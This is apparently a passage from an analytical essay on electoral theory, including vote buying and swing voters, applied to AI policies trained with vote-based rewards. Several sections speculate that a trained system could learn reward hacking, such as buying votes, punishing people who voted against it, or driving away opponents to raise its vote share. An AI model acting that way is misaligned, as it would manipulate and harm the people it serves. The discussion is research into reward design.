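*Majority Rule and Utilitarian Welfare* (Krishna and Morgan, 2012) shows that turnout can align majority voting with welfare even without uncertain loyalties. In its model, people choose between two candidates, and each person knows how much they would gain if their preferred candidate won. If everyone must vote, the candidate with more supporters wins, however little those supporters care. If voting is voluntary and carries some burden, such as the time it takes, people vote only when this burden is less than their gain multiplied by the chance that their vote is pivotal.

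Suppose 90% of people prefer A and would gain 0.1 each, while 10% prefer B and would gain 1 each. B is better for welfare because its average gain across the population is 0.10, compared with 0.09 for A. If voting costs range evenly from 0 to 1, B's supporters are about ten times as likely to vote, so B can expect more votes despite having a ninth as many supporters. A's supporters are slightly more likely to be pivotal because their side is behind, which narrows B's lead but can't eliminate it. If A drew level, this advantage would disappear, and its supporters' smaller total stake would put A behind again. Krishna and Morgan prove that in large elections the candidate who is better for welfare almost certainly wins. According to Duggan, Ledyard's *The pure theory of large two-candidate elections* (1984) derived a similar welfare result from costly voting.

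The result is specific to simple majority rule. If A needs twice as many votes as B to win, B's supporters get four times as much weight as A's. The result also assumes that the burden of voting doesn't vary with what people want or how much they care. If the burden were twice as great for one group as for another with the same stake in the outcome, its members would be about half as likely to vote, and would have about half the weight.

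Turnout can even reverse which groups the parties favour. Lindbeck and Weibull consider people who vote only if one party is better for them by at least some threshold. Suppose loyalties follow a logistic distribution and the threshold is 3 units of utility. In a group with no overall leaning, fewer than one person in ten votes. In a group that leans towards one party by 3 units on average, about half do. The second group has less than a fifth of the first group's weight when everyone votes, but almost three times its weight when people can abstain. This is because the parties then compete for people who are undecided about whether to vote, many of whom have a clear favourite.

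A training signal based on every simulated voter's choice between two policies corresponds to compulsory voting, so differences in turnout can't correct or distort each group's weight. They can do either if developers instead collect ratings from whoever chooses to give them.

Lack of information also lowers a group's weight, because people who don't know what a party has offered them can't reward it for the offer. Suppose two groups have equal densities and logarithmic utility, but only half of the second group hears about the parties' offers while the rest vote on loyalty alone. The second group's weight halves, and a budget of 24 splits into 16 and 8, although the two groups have the same needs and loyalties. The welfare loss equals that from discarding about 6% of the budget.

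Grossman and Helpman (1996), in *Electoral Competition and Special Interest Politics*, add campaign contributions. In their model, each party behaves as if it were maximising a weighted sum of informed voters' welfare and interest-group members' welfare. The party expected to win a majority caters more to the interest groups. Lindbeck and Weibull also mention that people may overlook small changes in their taxes. A party could then win more votes by making a large payment to a minority than it loses by spreading the cost over everyone else.

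### Why a party might favour its core voters

In the model so far, both parties neglect strongly loyal groups, including their own supporters. They might not neglect a loyal group that is easier to serve than others. Lindbeck and Weibull allow for administrative costs and find that groups that are expensive to reach receive less. If densities are equal, the result still maximises welfare, because spending more on expensive groups would leave less for everyone else. However, Lindbeck and Weibull assume that both parties face the same costs.

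*The Determinants of Success of Special Interests in Redistributive Politics* (Dixit and Londregan, 1996) allows parties to differ in how efficiently they deliver benefits to each group. A party may waste less of what it spends on a group because it knows the group's neighbourhoods, employers and local leaders. If both parties can deliver benefits equally well to every group, both pursue the groups whose votes respond most to benefits. If each party is better at delivering benefits to its own supporters, each may favour those supporters instead, which is known as machine politics.

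A party now compares groups by multiplying the marginal utility of a payment by the group's density and by the share of spending that reaches it. Suppose a party has 24 units to divide between a core group with a density of 0.2 and a swing group of the same size with a density of 0.25. Utility is the square root of what arrives. If nothing is lost, the party spends 9.4 on the core group and 14.6 on the swing group. If half of what it sends to the swing group is lost, it spends 13.5 on the core group and 10.5 on the swing group, which receives only 5.3.

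Favouring the core group can be consistent with pursuing welfare in this case. A party with the same losses that weighted everyone equally would spend even more on the core group, 16. But a different party might be able to improve welfare by serving the swing group without those losses. In the original example with a budget of 24, by contrast, the densities differ by a factor of five, so with square-root utility a party would favour the loyal group only if money were more than 25 times as likely to reach it.

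Dixit and Londregan also find that a party may tax its core supporters and spend the money on other voters. Taxing core supporters loses few votes if they are unlikely to leave the party. A group therefore isn't guaranteed to benefit just because a party can deliver benefits to it efficiently.

Drazen and Yucel (2016), in *Electoral Strategies*, point out that Dixit and Londregan depart from the usual definition of a party's core voters by defining them as people whom the party can win over with benefits more effectively than its rival can. These voters need not have a strong prior attachment to the party. This matters when interpreting evidence, because spending on a party's past supporters could reflect either their loyalty or how easily the party can deliver benefits to them.

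Gary Cox and Mathew McCubbins gave a different reason for favouring core voters in *Electoral Politics as a Redistributive Game* (1986). They argued that politicians are in closest contact with their own supporters and so can best predict how those supporters will respond to benefits. Swing voters are harder to predict, and opponents are harder still. A politician who dislikes risk will therefore spend more on supporters, even if swing voters would yield more votes on average.

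Suppose each unit spent on core voters reliably wins 4 votes. Each unit spent on swing voters wins either 1 vote or 9, with equal probability, depending on whether the politician has understood what they want. Spending 10 units on core voters wins 40 votes. Spending them on swing voters wins 50 on average, but could win only 10. A politician who maximises expected votes chooses the swing voters, while a sufficiently cautious one chooses the core. The disagreement with Lindbeck and Weibull is therefore partly about how much risk politicians will accept and partly about how well they know what swing voters want.

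Core voters may also need a reason to turn out. Drazen and Yucel let voters abstain in their model and find that a candidate can win the same electorate by appealing to swing voters, core voters or a mixture of the two. This makes it harder to infer a general rule from one successful campaign.

### What a policy without a party would learn

A learned policy has no activists, ideology or long-standing supporters, but Lindbeck and Weibull's result still applies because loyalty in their model covers everything that affects a vote except the payment. With simulated voters, it could include a preference for a familiar rule, or behaviour that the researchers' model can't explain. The policy will give more weight to groups whose predicted votes respond more strongly to benefits, if it can tell the groups apart.

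Errors in the voter model can therefore affect who benefits. If researchers have little data on a minority, their model may predict that its members vote almost at random, whatever they receive. The policy would then neglect them like the loyal group in the example, even if they would actually respond as strongly as anyone else. More data could raise the minority's payments without any change in what its members want.

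Dixit and Londregan's theory predicts no favouritism towards a core when a policy only divides cash by formula, because all the money reaches the people it is meant for. Such favouritism could arise when a system provides a service. An assistant that works better in some languages than in others gives speakers of those languages more benefit for the same effort. If it learned from votes where to direct its effort, it might favour those speakers even though they had no attachment to it.

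Cox and McCubbins's argument from risk doesn't apply to ordinary reinforcement learning with a vote-share reward, since this training maximises the expected reward regardless of how much the reward varies. Developers can add caution, for instance by penalising a policy when the voter model's predictions are uncertain. This helps stop the policy from exploiting the model's mistakes, but it would also steer benefits towards the people whose votes the model predicts best, much as a cautious politician favours familiar supporters.

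A policy could also acquire something like a party's core voters through repeated training. In Roemer (2008), *A Positive Theory of Income Taxation*, one faction of each party represents the people who voted for it at the last election, weighting each income level by the share who did so. The other faction insists on matching the rival's offer to swing voters. The parties end up treating a range of middle-income voters identically, but the left party is more generous to people on low incomes and the right party to people on high incomes. A policy trained once from scratch has no previous voters to represent. But if a developer keeps retraining a system on votes from its current users, those who left because it served them badly no longer have any weight.

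## Maximising votes and maximising the chance of winning

The parties in Lindbeck and Weibull's basic model want as many votes as possible, so every vote is worth the same to them. A party that cares only about winning gains nothing from a vote that doesn't change the result. Developers who train a system on votes also have to choose between these two goals. A vote-share reward equals the number or fraction of votes won, while a victory reward is 1 if the policy wins a majority and 0 otherwise. The two rewards can favour different people even when they are calculated from the same ballots.

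### What an extra unit earns under each reward

Let p_i be the chance that person i votes for the policy, and suppose that people's votes are independent of each other once the offers are fixed. As before, a small extra payment to this person raises expected votes at the rate

f_i × v′(x_i).

Here f_i is the person's responsiveness, or how much an extra unit of utility raises p_i, and v′(x_i) is the marginal utility of the payment. The product is the person's influence on the policy.

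For the victory reward, take an odd number of voters and set person i aside. The policy wins if the others already give it a majority, or if the others split evenly and person i votes for it:

P(win) = P(majority without i) + P(others split evenly) × p_i.

Only p_i depends on what person i receives, so the chance of winning rises at the rate

P(others split evenly) × f_i × v′(x_i).

Person i is pivotal exactly when the others split evenly. The victory reward therefore multiplies each person's pull by their chance of being pivotal. Lindbeck and Weibull derive this for two parties that can pay each person separately. *Generic Difference of Expected Vote Share and Probability of Victory Maximization* (Patty, 2004) extends it to any number of candidates.

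Suppose two policies compete for the votes of three people. One person leans towards the first policy by 3 units of utility, one is undecided and one leans towards the second policy by 3 units. Each person's chance of voting for the first policy follows the logistic curve. For now, both policies make everyone the same offer.

| | Leans to first policy | Undecided | Leans to second policy |
|---|---|---|---|
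| Chance of voting for the first policy | 95% | 50% | 5% |
| Responsiveness | 0.045 | 0.25 | 0.045 |
| Chance of being pivotal | 50% | 91% | 50% |
| Relative pull, vote-share reward | 1 | 5.5 | 1 |
| Relative pull, victory reward | 1 | 10 | 1 |

The undecided person is usually pivotal because the other two usually vote opposite ways. Each of the other two is pivotal only half the time, because the undecided person is equally likely to vote either way.

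If each policy has 12 units to divide among three people and utility is the logarithm of the payment, competition for vote share leads both policies to offer the undecided person 8.8 units and the others 1.6 each. Competition for victory leads them to offer the undecided person about 10 units and the others about 1 each. If money is equally valuable to all three people, the welfare loss equals that from throwing away 30% of the budget in the first case and 46% in the second.

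The extra effect of the victory reward depends on the group being small. With 33 people of each type instead of one, everyone has nearly the same chance of being pivotal, and the undecided people have about 5.6 times the pull of the others, hardly more than under vote share.

### When one side is ahead

Lindbeck and Weibull show that in a large electorate with equally popular parties, maximising votes and maximising the chance of winning lead to the same conditions for a stable division of money. If one party is ahead, maximising the chance of winning shifts money towards that party's supporters.

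Suppose that, when both policies make identical offers, two people would each vote for the first policy with a 90% chance and a third person with a 10% chance. All three are equally responsive, so under a vote-share reward both policies offer 4 units to each person. But each supporter is pivotal when the other supporter and the opponent vote differently, which happens 82% of the time. The opponent is pivotal only when the two supporters vote differently, which happens 18% of the time. Under a victory reward, with logarithmic utility, both policies therefore offer the supporters 5.4 units each and the opponent 1.2.

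The trailing side also favours the leading party's supporters, since it can win only if some of them defect. Lindbeck and Weibull explain that setting aside one of these supporters makes the remaining voters more evenly balanced, and so more likely to tie.

A leading party may therefore spend more on its own supporters than on its opponents because its supporters are pivotal, not because they are loyal or easier to deliver benefits to. In this example, the trailing party would spend its money the same way.

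In a large electorate with the same proportions, supporters would still be about 2.5 times as likely to be pivotal as opponents. But the leading side would be almost certain to win, so moving money would barely change its chances. A system trained on a victory reward against a weak rival may therefore learn little about how to divide the budget once it wins nearly every time. A vote-share reward would still be higher for a wide win than for a narrow one.

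A reward can also combine the two goals. In *The Race to the Base* (Bernhardt, Buisseret and Hidir, 2018), parties want a majority of seats but also care about how many seats they hold. When the parties are nearly equal in strength, both target the median voter in the median district. When one is moderately weaker, it targets its core supporters instead, while the stronger party stays at the centre.

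### The five-person fund with uncertain votes

In the original example, policy B (4 each for three people, nothing for two) beat policy A (3 for everyone) because everyone was certain to vote for the larger benefit. Suppose instead that someone who would get d more units from B than from A votes for B with probability

1/(1 + e^(−sd)).

The slope, s, measures how closely votes follow payments. At a slope of zero everyone votes at random, and as the slope rises people become more likely to choose the policy that gives them more.

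| Slope | Chance that someone paid 4 votes for B | Chance that someone paid 0 votes for B | B's expected vote share | B's chance of a majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 5% | 45.8% | 43.1% |
| 1.4 | 80% | 1.5% | 48.7% | 52.7% |
| 2 | 88% | 0.2% | 52.9% | 68.5% |
| No uncertainty | 100% | 0% | 60% | 100% |

At a slope of 1, A is ahead on both measures. Each of B's three winners is 23 percentage points more likely to vote for B than someone choosing at random, and each of its two losers is 45 points less likely. The losses outweigh the gains, as they do in welfare. At a slope of 2, the figures are 38 and almost 50, so the gains outweigh the losses. Losing 3 units hurts a person three times as much as losing 1, but B can lose no more than that person's one vote.

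At a slope of 1.4, the two rewards rank B differently. B gets fewer than half the votes on average but wins more often than not, because its wins are narrow and some of its defeats are heavy. It gets exactly three votes about half the time and more than three only 1.5% of the time, but one vote or none about 10% of the time. The size of a defeat affects the vote-share reward but not the victory reward. The rankings differ in this way at slopes from about 1.3 to 1.57.

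Uncertainty about votes therefore favours the better policy here, and less of it is needed under a vote-share reward. When votes are very uncertain, the expected vote roughly follows the total, as it did for the flood wall. But the system responds to the uncertainty in the voter model, which may differ from the uncertainty in people's behaviour. If developers replace each simulated person's probabilities with that person's more likely choice, B gets 60% of the votes and wins every time, however unpredictable real people are.

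The disagreement at a slope of 1.4 would also largely disappear in a big electorate. If 1,000 copies of the group (5,000 people) voted together, chance variations would mostly cancel out. B's expected vote share would still be 48.7%, but its chance of a majority would fall to about 0.2%. The choice of reward matters more when each vote involves only a few people, as in the investment games that researchers have used to train redistribution policies.

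Uncertainty that affects everyone at once can also make the two rewards rank all offers in the same order. Drazen and Yucel consider an event such as bad weather, which keeps an unpredictable fraction of each candidate's supporters at home. If this fraction doesn't depend on what the candidates offer, a candidate's chance of winning always rises with the share of people who intend to vote for them.

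Patty proves that when votes are independent, an offer that meets the conditions for maximising expected votes almost never also meets those for maximising the chance of winning. The theorem doesn't establish how far apart the best offers are, and they may be very close. *Plurality and Probability of Victory*, an earlier paper by Patty, finds that the two goals have the same best replies in two-candidate elections if, whatever the candidates propose, all voters are equally likely to support a given candidate. A targetable benefit breaks this condition, because giving voters different amounts makes some more likely than others to support a candidate.

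### Winning states instead of votes

American presidential elections apply the victory reward at two levels. In every state except Maine and Nebraska, the candidate with the most votes receives all of its electoral votes, and a majority of electoral votes wins the presidency. Winning over a voter therefore changes the result only if the state is evenly split and its electoral votes are decisive.

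In an election with three states holding 49, 49 and 2 electoral votes, a candidate who wanted as many electoral votes as possible would largely ignore the small state. But any two states form a majority, so if each state is equally likely to go either way, all three are equally likely to be decisive. A candidate who wanted only to win would therefore have as much reason to campaign in the small state as in a large one. *Election Goals and the Allocation of Campaign Resources* (Snyder, 1989) compares these two goals for parties competing for seats in a legislature, and finds that they can lead to qualitatively different behaviour.

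The Banzhaf power index is based on how often a voter would be pivotal if everyone else were equally likely to vote either way. *A New Campaign Resource Allocation Model*, which presents an early model of presidential campaigns, finds that spending in proportion to this index is locally optimal for candidates who have equal budgets and want to maximise their chance of winning. In the Electoral College, that means spending disproportionately in large states. The index doesn't use state polling data, so it can't distinguish a large state that either side might win from one that always votes the same way.

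Strömberg (2008), in *How the Electoral College Influences Campaigns and Policy*, uses forecasts to estimate how candidates should divide their time among states to maximise the chance of winning. In both 2000 and 2004, the model's recommendations and the candidates' actual visits had a correlation of 0.9 across states. This is good evidence that campaigns try to win, but visits impose little burden on voters and don't show that government benefits follow the same pattern.

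The most closely divided state is not always the most valuable. Suppose one candidate leads by 60% to 40% nationally, and most of the uncertainty is about swings that affect every state equally. The trailing candidate can win only with a large national swing. That swing would make the race close in states where the leader is now ahead by about 60% to 40%, and the trailing candidate would comfortably win the states that are now evenly divided.

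Campaigns have become much more concentrated. In 1976, California received 12% of candidate visits and New York 10%, but by 2020 campaigns neglected both states (Strömberg, 2024, *The Electoral College*). Inequality in visits per voter more than doubled over that period. Strömberg attributes the change to growing political differences between states and to better polls, which let candidates identify earlier which states they can ignore. The extra weight given to small states has almost no effect on this inequality.

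Strömberg's model predicts that candidates would spread their attention much more evenly across states under a national popular vote. They would still pursue swing voters, but they would do so in every state, because the share of swing voters varies less between states than the chance that a state decides the election.

### Shared goods and favoured minorities

A vote-share reward isn't always better for welfare. In Lizzeri and Persico's model, where each voter owns one unit of money, a rival can beat any fixed offer when the public good's value, G, is between 1 and 2, so candidates randomise. Candidates who want to win offer the public good half the time, whatever the exact value of G, while those who want as many votes as possible offer it with probability G − 1.

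At G = 1.75, the public good therefore appears 75% of the time under the vote-share goal and 50% under the victory goal. At G = 1.25, which matches the five-person fund (15 units of benefit against 12 in cash), the figures are 25% and 50%. The vote-share goal gives the better result only when G is above 1.5.

The margin of victory explains the difference. Transfers can win almost 80% of the votes against a public good worth 1.25, and just over 57% against one worth 1.75. A vote-share reward therefore makes transfers more attractive in the first case, while a victory reward is the same in both. Different assumptions seem to explain why vote share favoured the shared good over a wider range of slopes in the five-person example. Votes there were uncertain and B could pay only three people, whereas Lizzeri and Persico assume a very large electorate that always votes for the better offer.

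When candidates offer money, they divide it the same way under both goals. At G = 1.75, half the voters get between 0 and 0.25 units each and the other half get between 1.75 and 2. Nobody gets an amount in between, because a voter offered slightly less than the public good is worth would still choose the public good.

The problem is worse when candidates must win districts. A candidate who needs a majority of votes in a majority of districts can win with just over a quarter of all voters. Promises of transfers can therefore defeat the public good unless it is worth more than four times its cost. If it is worth between one and four times its cost, candidates offer it at most half the time.

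*Incentives to Cultivate Favored Minorities Under Alternative Electoral Systems* (Myerson, 1993) compares voting rules in a model where all voters are identical and candidates only divide money. With two candidates, both randomise as in the money-dividing game, and Lizzeri and Persico show that this holds whether candidates maximise their votes or their chance of winning. With more candidates, the voting rule matters. Promises are most unequal in elections for several seats under rules that can guarantee minorities representation. A candidate can then win a seat with a small share of the votes, so candidates do better by concentrating benefits on a few people.

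*Theoretical comparisons of electoral systems* (Myerson, 1999) works out when a shared good survives competition between K equally serious candidates. If each person votes for one candidate, a candidate who doesn't promise the good can win with just over 1/K of the votes when all the others promise it. The good therefore survives only if it is worth more than K times its cost. Under approval voting, where people can support as many candidates as they like, it needs to be worth only twice its cost, however many candidates there are.

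A developer who puts five policies on one ballot and rewards the one that gets the most votes may therefore teach a system to concentrate benefits on just over a fifth of the voters. If the policies competed in pairs instead, the system would need the votes of more than half of the voters to win each contest.

The inequality in election promises can differ from the inequality in incomes that follows. Using the model from Myerson's 1993 paper, Thorsten Giertz finds that plurality voting, where the candidate with the most votes wins, and proportional representation produce identical promises. But for any given number of parties, incomes after the election are more unequal under plurality voting.

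### Competing with a fixed rival or with a copy

A system can learn against a fixed rival, whose offer never changes, or through self-play, against copies of itself. Against a fixed rival, the system is trained towards the best reply to one offer. In self-play, the rival improves too, so training can settle only at an equilibrium, where neither copy gains by changing its offer. Patty's work on elections makes the same distinction between best replies and equilibria. Two rewards that always produce the same best replies must also have the same equilibria, but rewards that share an equilibrium can still produce different replies to some offers.

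The example with three people shows how much this can matter. Suppose their leanings come from the layout of the ballot, with one person tending to choose the policy listed first and another the policy listed second. The system's policy is listed first. The system has 12 units to divide, and utility is again the logarithm of the payment.

| Rival | Reward | Leans to system | Undecided | Leans to rival |
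|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed offer of 4 each | Vote share | 2.8 | 9.2 | 0 |
| Fixed offer of 4 each | Victory | 2.4 | 9.6 | 0 |
| Copy of the system | Vote share | 1.6 | 8.8 | 1.6 |
| Copy of the system | Victory | 1.0 | 10.0 | 1.0 |

Against the fixed rival, the system gives nothing to the person who leans towards the rival, because the rival always offers 4 and that person would need a very large payment to become likely to switch. In self-play, both sides end up offering this person a very small amount rather than nothing, because a small payment makes a large relative difference when the other side's offer is also small. But the person who leans towards the system does worse in self-play, because the rival no longer makes a generous offer that the system has to counter.

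A fixed rival can also leave part of the budget with no effect on the reward. If votes are certain and the rival always offers A's shared good, the system can win three votes with little more than 9 of its 12 units, and the rest isn't enough to win a fourth. Giving the rest to the three winners or the two losers changes neither the votes nor the result, so neither reward determines who gets it. In self-play, a copy could win by offering a little more to two of the winners and one of the losers, so how the system spends the rest can affect its reward.

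*Equilibrium Equivalence with J Candidates and N Voters* (Patty, 1999) identifies a case in which the choice of reward doesn't matter in self-play, at least for small changes. If both sides make the same offer and each voter is equally likely to choose either side, all voters are equally likely to be pivotal. So if no small change improves the offer under one reward, none improves it under the other. The result doesn't cover large changes. In the five-person example with a slope of 1.4, each voter is equally likely to choose either side when both offer A, but a side that switches to B raises its chance of winning and lowers its expected vote.

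The average reward in self-play is a poor guide to what a system has learned. If two copies are equally likely to appear on either side of the ballot, each gets half the votes and half the wins on average, whether both offer a shared good worth 15 or pay 12 units to a favoured few. A developer would have to examine the payments to tell the two cases apart.

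## Buying votes directly

In Lindbeck and Weibull's model, everyone receives what the winning party promised them, including people who voted against it. A party can instead pay only the people who vote for it. To target a promise well, a party needs to know in advance how people's votes respond to benefits, but it needs to find out how they voted only if payment depends on it.

| Offer | When the person receives it | What the buyer must observe |
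|---|---|---|
| Promised policy | If the party wins | The result |
| Payment for turning out | If the person votes at all | Who voted |
| Payment for a vote | If the person votes the buyer's way | That person's vote |
| Payment for a decisive vote | If that vote also changed the result | That person's vote and the exact count |

### When two buyers compete

In *Vote Buying* (2008), Dekel, Jackson and Wolinsky compare promises with payments for votes when two parties take turns raising offers they can't withdraw. In one example, the first of three voters prefers a victory for party X by 3.1 units, the second prefers X by 2.1, and the third prefers party Y by 5.1. Winning is worth 2.2 to X and 4.2 to Y, and all offers are in whole units.

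If the parties can only make promises, they compete for the second voter, whom Y can win over more cheaply than the first. Y has to promise 3 to outweigh this voter's preference for X. X responds by promising 1, Y raises its promise to 4, and X raises its promise to 2. Y would now have to promise 5, which is more than winning is worth to it, so X wins.

If the parties can pay for votes, Y wins by offering 1 unit per vote. X could match this, but Y would then raise its offer to 2, and X can't justify spending 4 units on the two votes it needs. The voters' preferences don't affect the result, because each voter sells to the higher bidder. Y would win even if the third voter also preferred X by 5.1, although the three voters would then lose 10.3 units between them and receive only 2 in payments. Dekel and colleagues assume that voters ignore the chance of casting the deciding vote, which is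 more realistic in a large election than in a group of three.

Payments for votes can also be much smaller than promises. If winning were worth 40.2 to X and 60.2 to Y in the original example, Y would win under either system. With promises, Y would have to offer the second voter 43 units, because X would be willing to promise up to 40. Buying votes would cost Y at most 2 units in total. A losing party never has to keep its promises, so it risks nothing by continuing to bid, whereas a buyer must pay for votes even if it loses. The weaker party therefore doesn't bid for votes, and the stronger one pays very little.

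Promises don't guarantee a good result for welfare either. In the original example, X would still win under promises if the third voter preferred Y by 500 units instead of 5.1, because only the preferences of voters near the middle affect who wins.

### Paying more people than a majority

Riker's argument for minimum winning coalitions suggests that a buyer should pay only a bare majority. Groseclose and Snyder (1996), in *Buying Supermajorities*, showed that a larger coalition can be cheaper if a rival has the last chance to bid.

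Suppose seven voters are indifferent between two options, and the rival will spend up to 12 units to break the buyer's majority. If the buyer pays four people, the rival has to win back only one of them, so each must receive about 12, for a total of 48. If the buyer pays all seven, the rival has to win back four, so payments of 3 each are enough, for a total of 21.

The table shows how the total depends on the rival's budget and on how strongly each voter opposes the buyer's option.

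| Each voter's opposition | Rival's budget | Pay 4 people | Pay 5 | Pay 6 | Pay 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 48 | 30 | 24 | **21** |
| 19.5 | 12 | **126** | 127.5 | 141 | 157.5 |
| 19.5 | 60 | 318 | 247.5 | **237** | 241.5 |

When voters strongly oppose the option, the buyer has to compensate each extra voter, so a bare majority can be cheapest. A larger coalition's protection is more valuable against a richer rival. In every case, the buyer should make all coalition members equally expensive to win back, because the rival would target the cheapest ones. Banks (2000), in *Buying Supermajorities in Finite Legislatures*, found an error in Groseclose and Snyder's condition for bare majorities, and they later repaired the condition with an extra assumption.

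Fehrler and Schneider (2019), in *Buying Supermajorities in the Lab*, tested the theory with 162 students who played the buyers in games with seven computerised voters. The buyers often paid more voters than a majority required, and they generally paid fewer when the voters were more opposed. But when the voters were strongly opposed, raising the rival's budget from 12 to 60 didn't lead buyers to pay more of them. About a third of the first-moving buyers offered nothing in that case, although winning would still have been profitable. The theory predicted behaviour less well when both buyers bid at the same time.

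The advantage of paying extra voters depends on the order of bidding. In Dekel and colleagues' game, both sides can keep responding, so neither has the advantage of bidding last.

### Capturing a committee for almost nothing

A buyer without a rival can do even better. In *Bribing Voters*, Dal Bó (2007) considers three neighbours who own a green space and vote on whether to sell it cheaply to a developer. Suppose the sale would hurt each neighbour by 100 units and benefit the developer by 50. The developer offers each neighbour 1 unit for voting yes, plus another 100 if that vote is decisive.

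| How the other two vote | Payoff from voting no | Payoff from voting yes |
|---|---|---|
| Both no | 0 | 1 |
| One yes, one no | 0 | −100 + 101 = 1 |
| Both yes | −100 | −99 |

Each neighbour is 1 unit better off voting yes than no, whatever the others do, so all three vote yes. No single vote is then decisive, so the developer pays only 3 units for a decision that harms the neighbours by 300. Agreeing beforehand to vote no doesn't help, because each neighbour would still gain by breaking the agreement.

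The scheme works only if the developer can see how everyone voted and the neighbours trust the offer. If the developer can pay only for individual votes, or only for the overall result, Dal Bó finds that success costs about 200, enough to compensate two of the three neighbours. This developer would give up, but one who stood to gain 250 would go ahead, even though the neighbours would lose 300. The scheme also costs more if people dislike the act of voting yes. If each neighbour disliked being seen to vote yes as much as losing 10 units, the original scheme would cost about 30. The scheme fails under a unanimity rule, because every yes vote is then decisive. A competing buyer would also stop the developer from winning the vote almost for free, unless competing was too expensive for that buyer to try.

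Uncertainty about other people's preferences can make votes cheaper even if the buyer pays each person only for their own vote. *Buying voters with uncertain instrumental preferences* (Louis-Sidois and Musolff, 2024) studies a committee whose members don't know how much the others would lose if the buyer wins. If each of three members could lose anything from 0 to 100, a buyer who wants to be certain of winning must pay either two members 100 each or all three just under 30 each. Paying the third member lowers the total from 200 to about 89 because each member is then less likely to cast the deciding vote and so demands less.

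Parties that make promises compete hardest for voters who are likely to be pivotal. But someone buying a committee's votes does better when no voter is pivotal, because the buyer has to compensate a pivotal voter for the decision's full effect on them.

### Whom party machines pay

In a secret ballot, people can take one party's payment and vote for another. A party can also refuse to pay once it has won. Stokes (2005), in *Perverse Accountability*, argues that repeated dealing can solve both problems. Political machines are parties that trade individual favours for support, and their local organisers often live among the voters for years. The organisers can guess fairly well how their neighbours voted and stop helping those who broke the bargain.

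In Stokes's model, a political machine pays people who are weakly opposed to it. Strong supporters can't credibly threaten to vote for someone else, so paying them is wasteful. Strong opponents won't change their votes for what the machine can offer.

The amount of monitoring such a bargain needs depends on how much voters lose by voting for the party. In a simple example, a bag of food is worth 5 units of utility to a voter, voters care about each election 80% as much as the one before it, and anyone the party catches voting against it gets no more food. If voting for the party lowers someone's utility by 2 units, that person will keep the bargain as long as the party detects at least one in six betrayals. If the loss is 4 units, the party must detect every betrayal, and if it is larger, no amount of monitoring is enough.

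In 2003, Stokes surveyed 2,000 people in four Argentine provinces. When asked whether party workers could find out how someone in their neighbourhood had voted, 37% said yes, 51% said no and 12% didn't know. Argentine parties supplied their own ballot papers, and one organiser described handing them to voters in a taxi so that nobody had time to swap them. The threat of being found out can work on anyone who believes parties know how people vote, though the survey doesn't establish that parties did know.

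Nichter (2008), in *Vote Buying or Turnout Buying?*, argues that much apparent vote buying is really payment for turning out. If a party pays strong supporters who might otherwise stay at home, it only needs to check that they went to the polls. Nichter tested both explanations on Stokes's Argentine data and found that the data fit turnout buying better, though he accepts that the two strategies coexist.

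One of Stokes's interviews shows how hard it is to tell the two explanations apart. An organiser for the Peronist party had ten bags of food for a neighbourhood of about 40 voters, and said she helped the people who complained most. Stokes suggests the food went to people whose future support was in doubt. But the organiser was also taking these people to the polls, and they asked for the food afterwards, which fits Nichter's explanation at least as well. Survey data on who likes the party can't fully settle the question either, because people may come to like a party that gives them food.

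More recent theory combines the two accounts. According to *The Machine Works* (2025), theorists hold that a machine should buy turnout from its supporters, votes from weak opponents and abstention from strong opponents. Changing an opponent's vote helps the machine most because it moves the margin by two votes, while turnout and abstention each move it by one. The paper criticises survey questions and experiments that don't distinguish between these payments.

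Political machines tend to pay poor people, so the payments themselves could raise welfare. But Stokes considers vote buying harmful because a party that can punish people for their votes is under less pressure to govern well and provide public goods.

### When politicians can use force

Robinson and Torvik (2009) show in *The Real Swing Voter's Curse* that the responsiveness that attracts benefits to swing voters can also make them targets for violence. Their model has three equal-sized groups: the incumbent's supporters, the opposition's supporters and swing voters. The winner keeps whatever it hasn't promised to voters, and the incumbent can pay to stop one group from voting.

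Suppose that holding power is worth 100 units, that swing voters respond to money four times as strongly as other people, and that a last-minute change in popularity could be worth up to 20 units to either side. In a free election, both sides promise 70 units to the swing voters and nothing to anyone else. The winner keeps 30, and each side wins half the time, so the incumbent can expect 15. If the incumbent excludes the swing voters, both sides compete for people who respond less, and each promises only 60. The incumbent can expect 20, minus the cost of using force, and so gains from excluding them if force costs less than 5.

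Excluding swing voters would raise promises instead of lowering them if swing voters were less than twice as responsive as the others, because each remaining vote matters more in a smaller electorate. The incumbent could also exclude the opposition's supporters, which would improve its chance of winning but leave the expensive swing voters in the electorate. Excluding swing voters is the better choice when supporters on both sides are only weakly attached to their parties.

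Robinson and Torvik cite Zimbabwe as an example. During the 1980 election campaign, people reported more intimidation in areas where both liberation parties had support than in areas strongly committed to one party. This is suggestive, but a contested area may contain many loyal supporters of both parties and few swing voters. A government crackdown in 2005 hit supporters of the ruling party as well as its opponents.

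### Could a learned policy buy votes?

None of these works studies a trained system, so we can only infer the conditions under which one could learn the same strategies. It would have to be able to pay people individually and make each payment depend on that person's vote. If it divides the money before people vote, it can't withhold a payment from someone who then votes against it.

The system could punish that person in a later round if it met the same people again and its inputs included their earlier votes. Training would also have to reward it for votes won in later rounds, because a system rewarded only for the current vote gains nothing by punishing someone who has already voted.

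The simulated voters would also have to respond to the threat. If researchers build them from records of people who never faced conditional payments, the simulated voters may ignore past punishments, and the system would then gain nothing by punishing anyone. It would also gain nothing by paying for turnout if every simulated voter always votes.

Dal Bó's scheme can work in a single vote. The system would have to announce its offers beforehand and see the individual votes and the count afterwards, and voters would have to understand and believe the offers. A policy that only outputs a division of money cannot make such offers, but one that outputs a payment rule might be able to.

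The system could exclude voters if it could make them leave the group that votes. Robinson and Torvik's incumbent excludes swing voters to keep more money, but a policy rewarded only for votes gains no reward from unspent money. It would have more reason to drive away firm opponents. If three out of five people support it, losing one opponent raises its share of the vote from 60% to 75%. A reward equal to the number of votes in favour would not change.

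## Whether governments favour swing voters: evidence from public spending

Governments have also long used public money to compete for votes, and public accounts show where that money went. But researchers have to estimate where the swing voters live and where the money would have gone if the government had ignored votes. Most of the disagreement in this field comes from those two estimates.

### A Swedish grant programme

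Most grants from central to local government follow rules that leave ministers little choice. But in the late 1990s, the Swedish government could freely choose who received grants from a temporary programme for environmental projects. Matz Dahlberg and Eva Johansson studied the programme in *On the Vote Purchasing Behavior of Incumbent Governments* (2002). They used a national election survey to estimate the share of swing voters in each of 20 regions, then compared the regions' success in winning grants.

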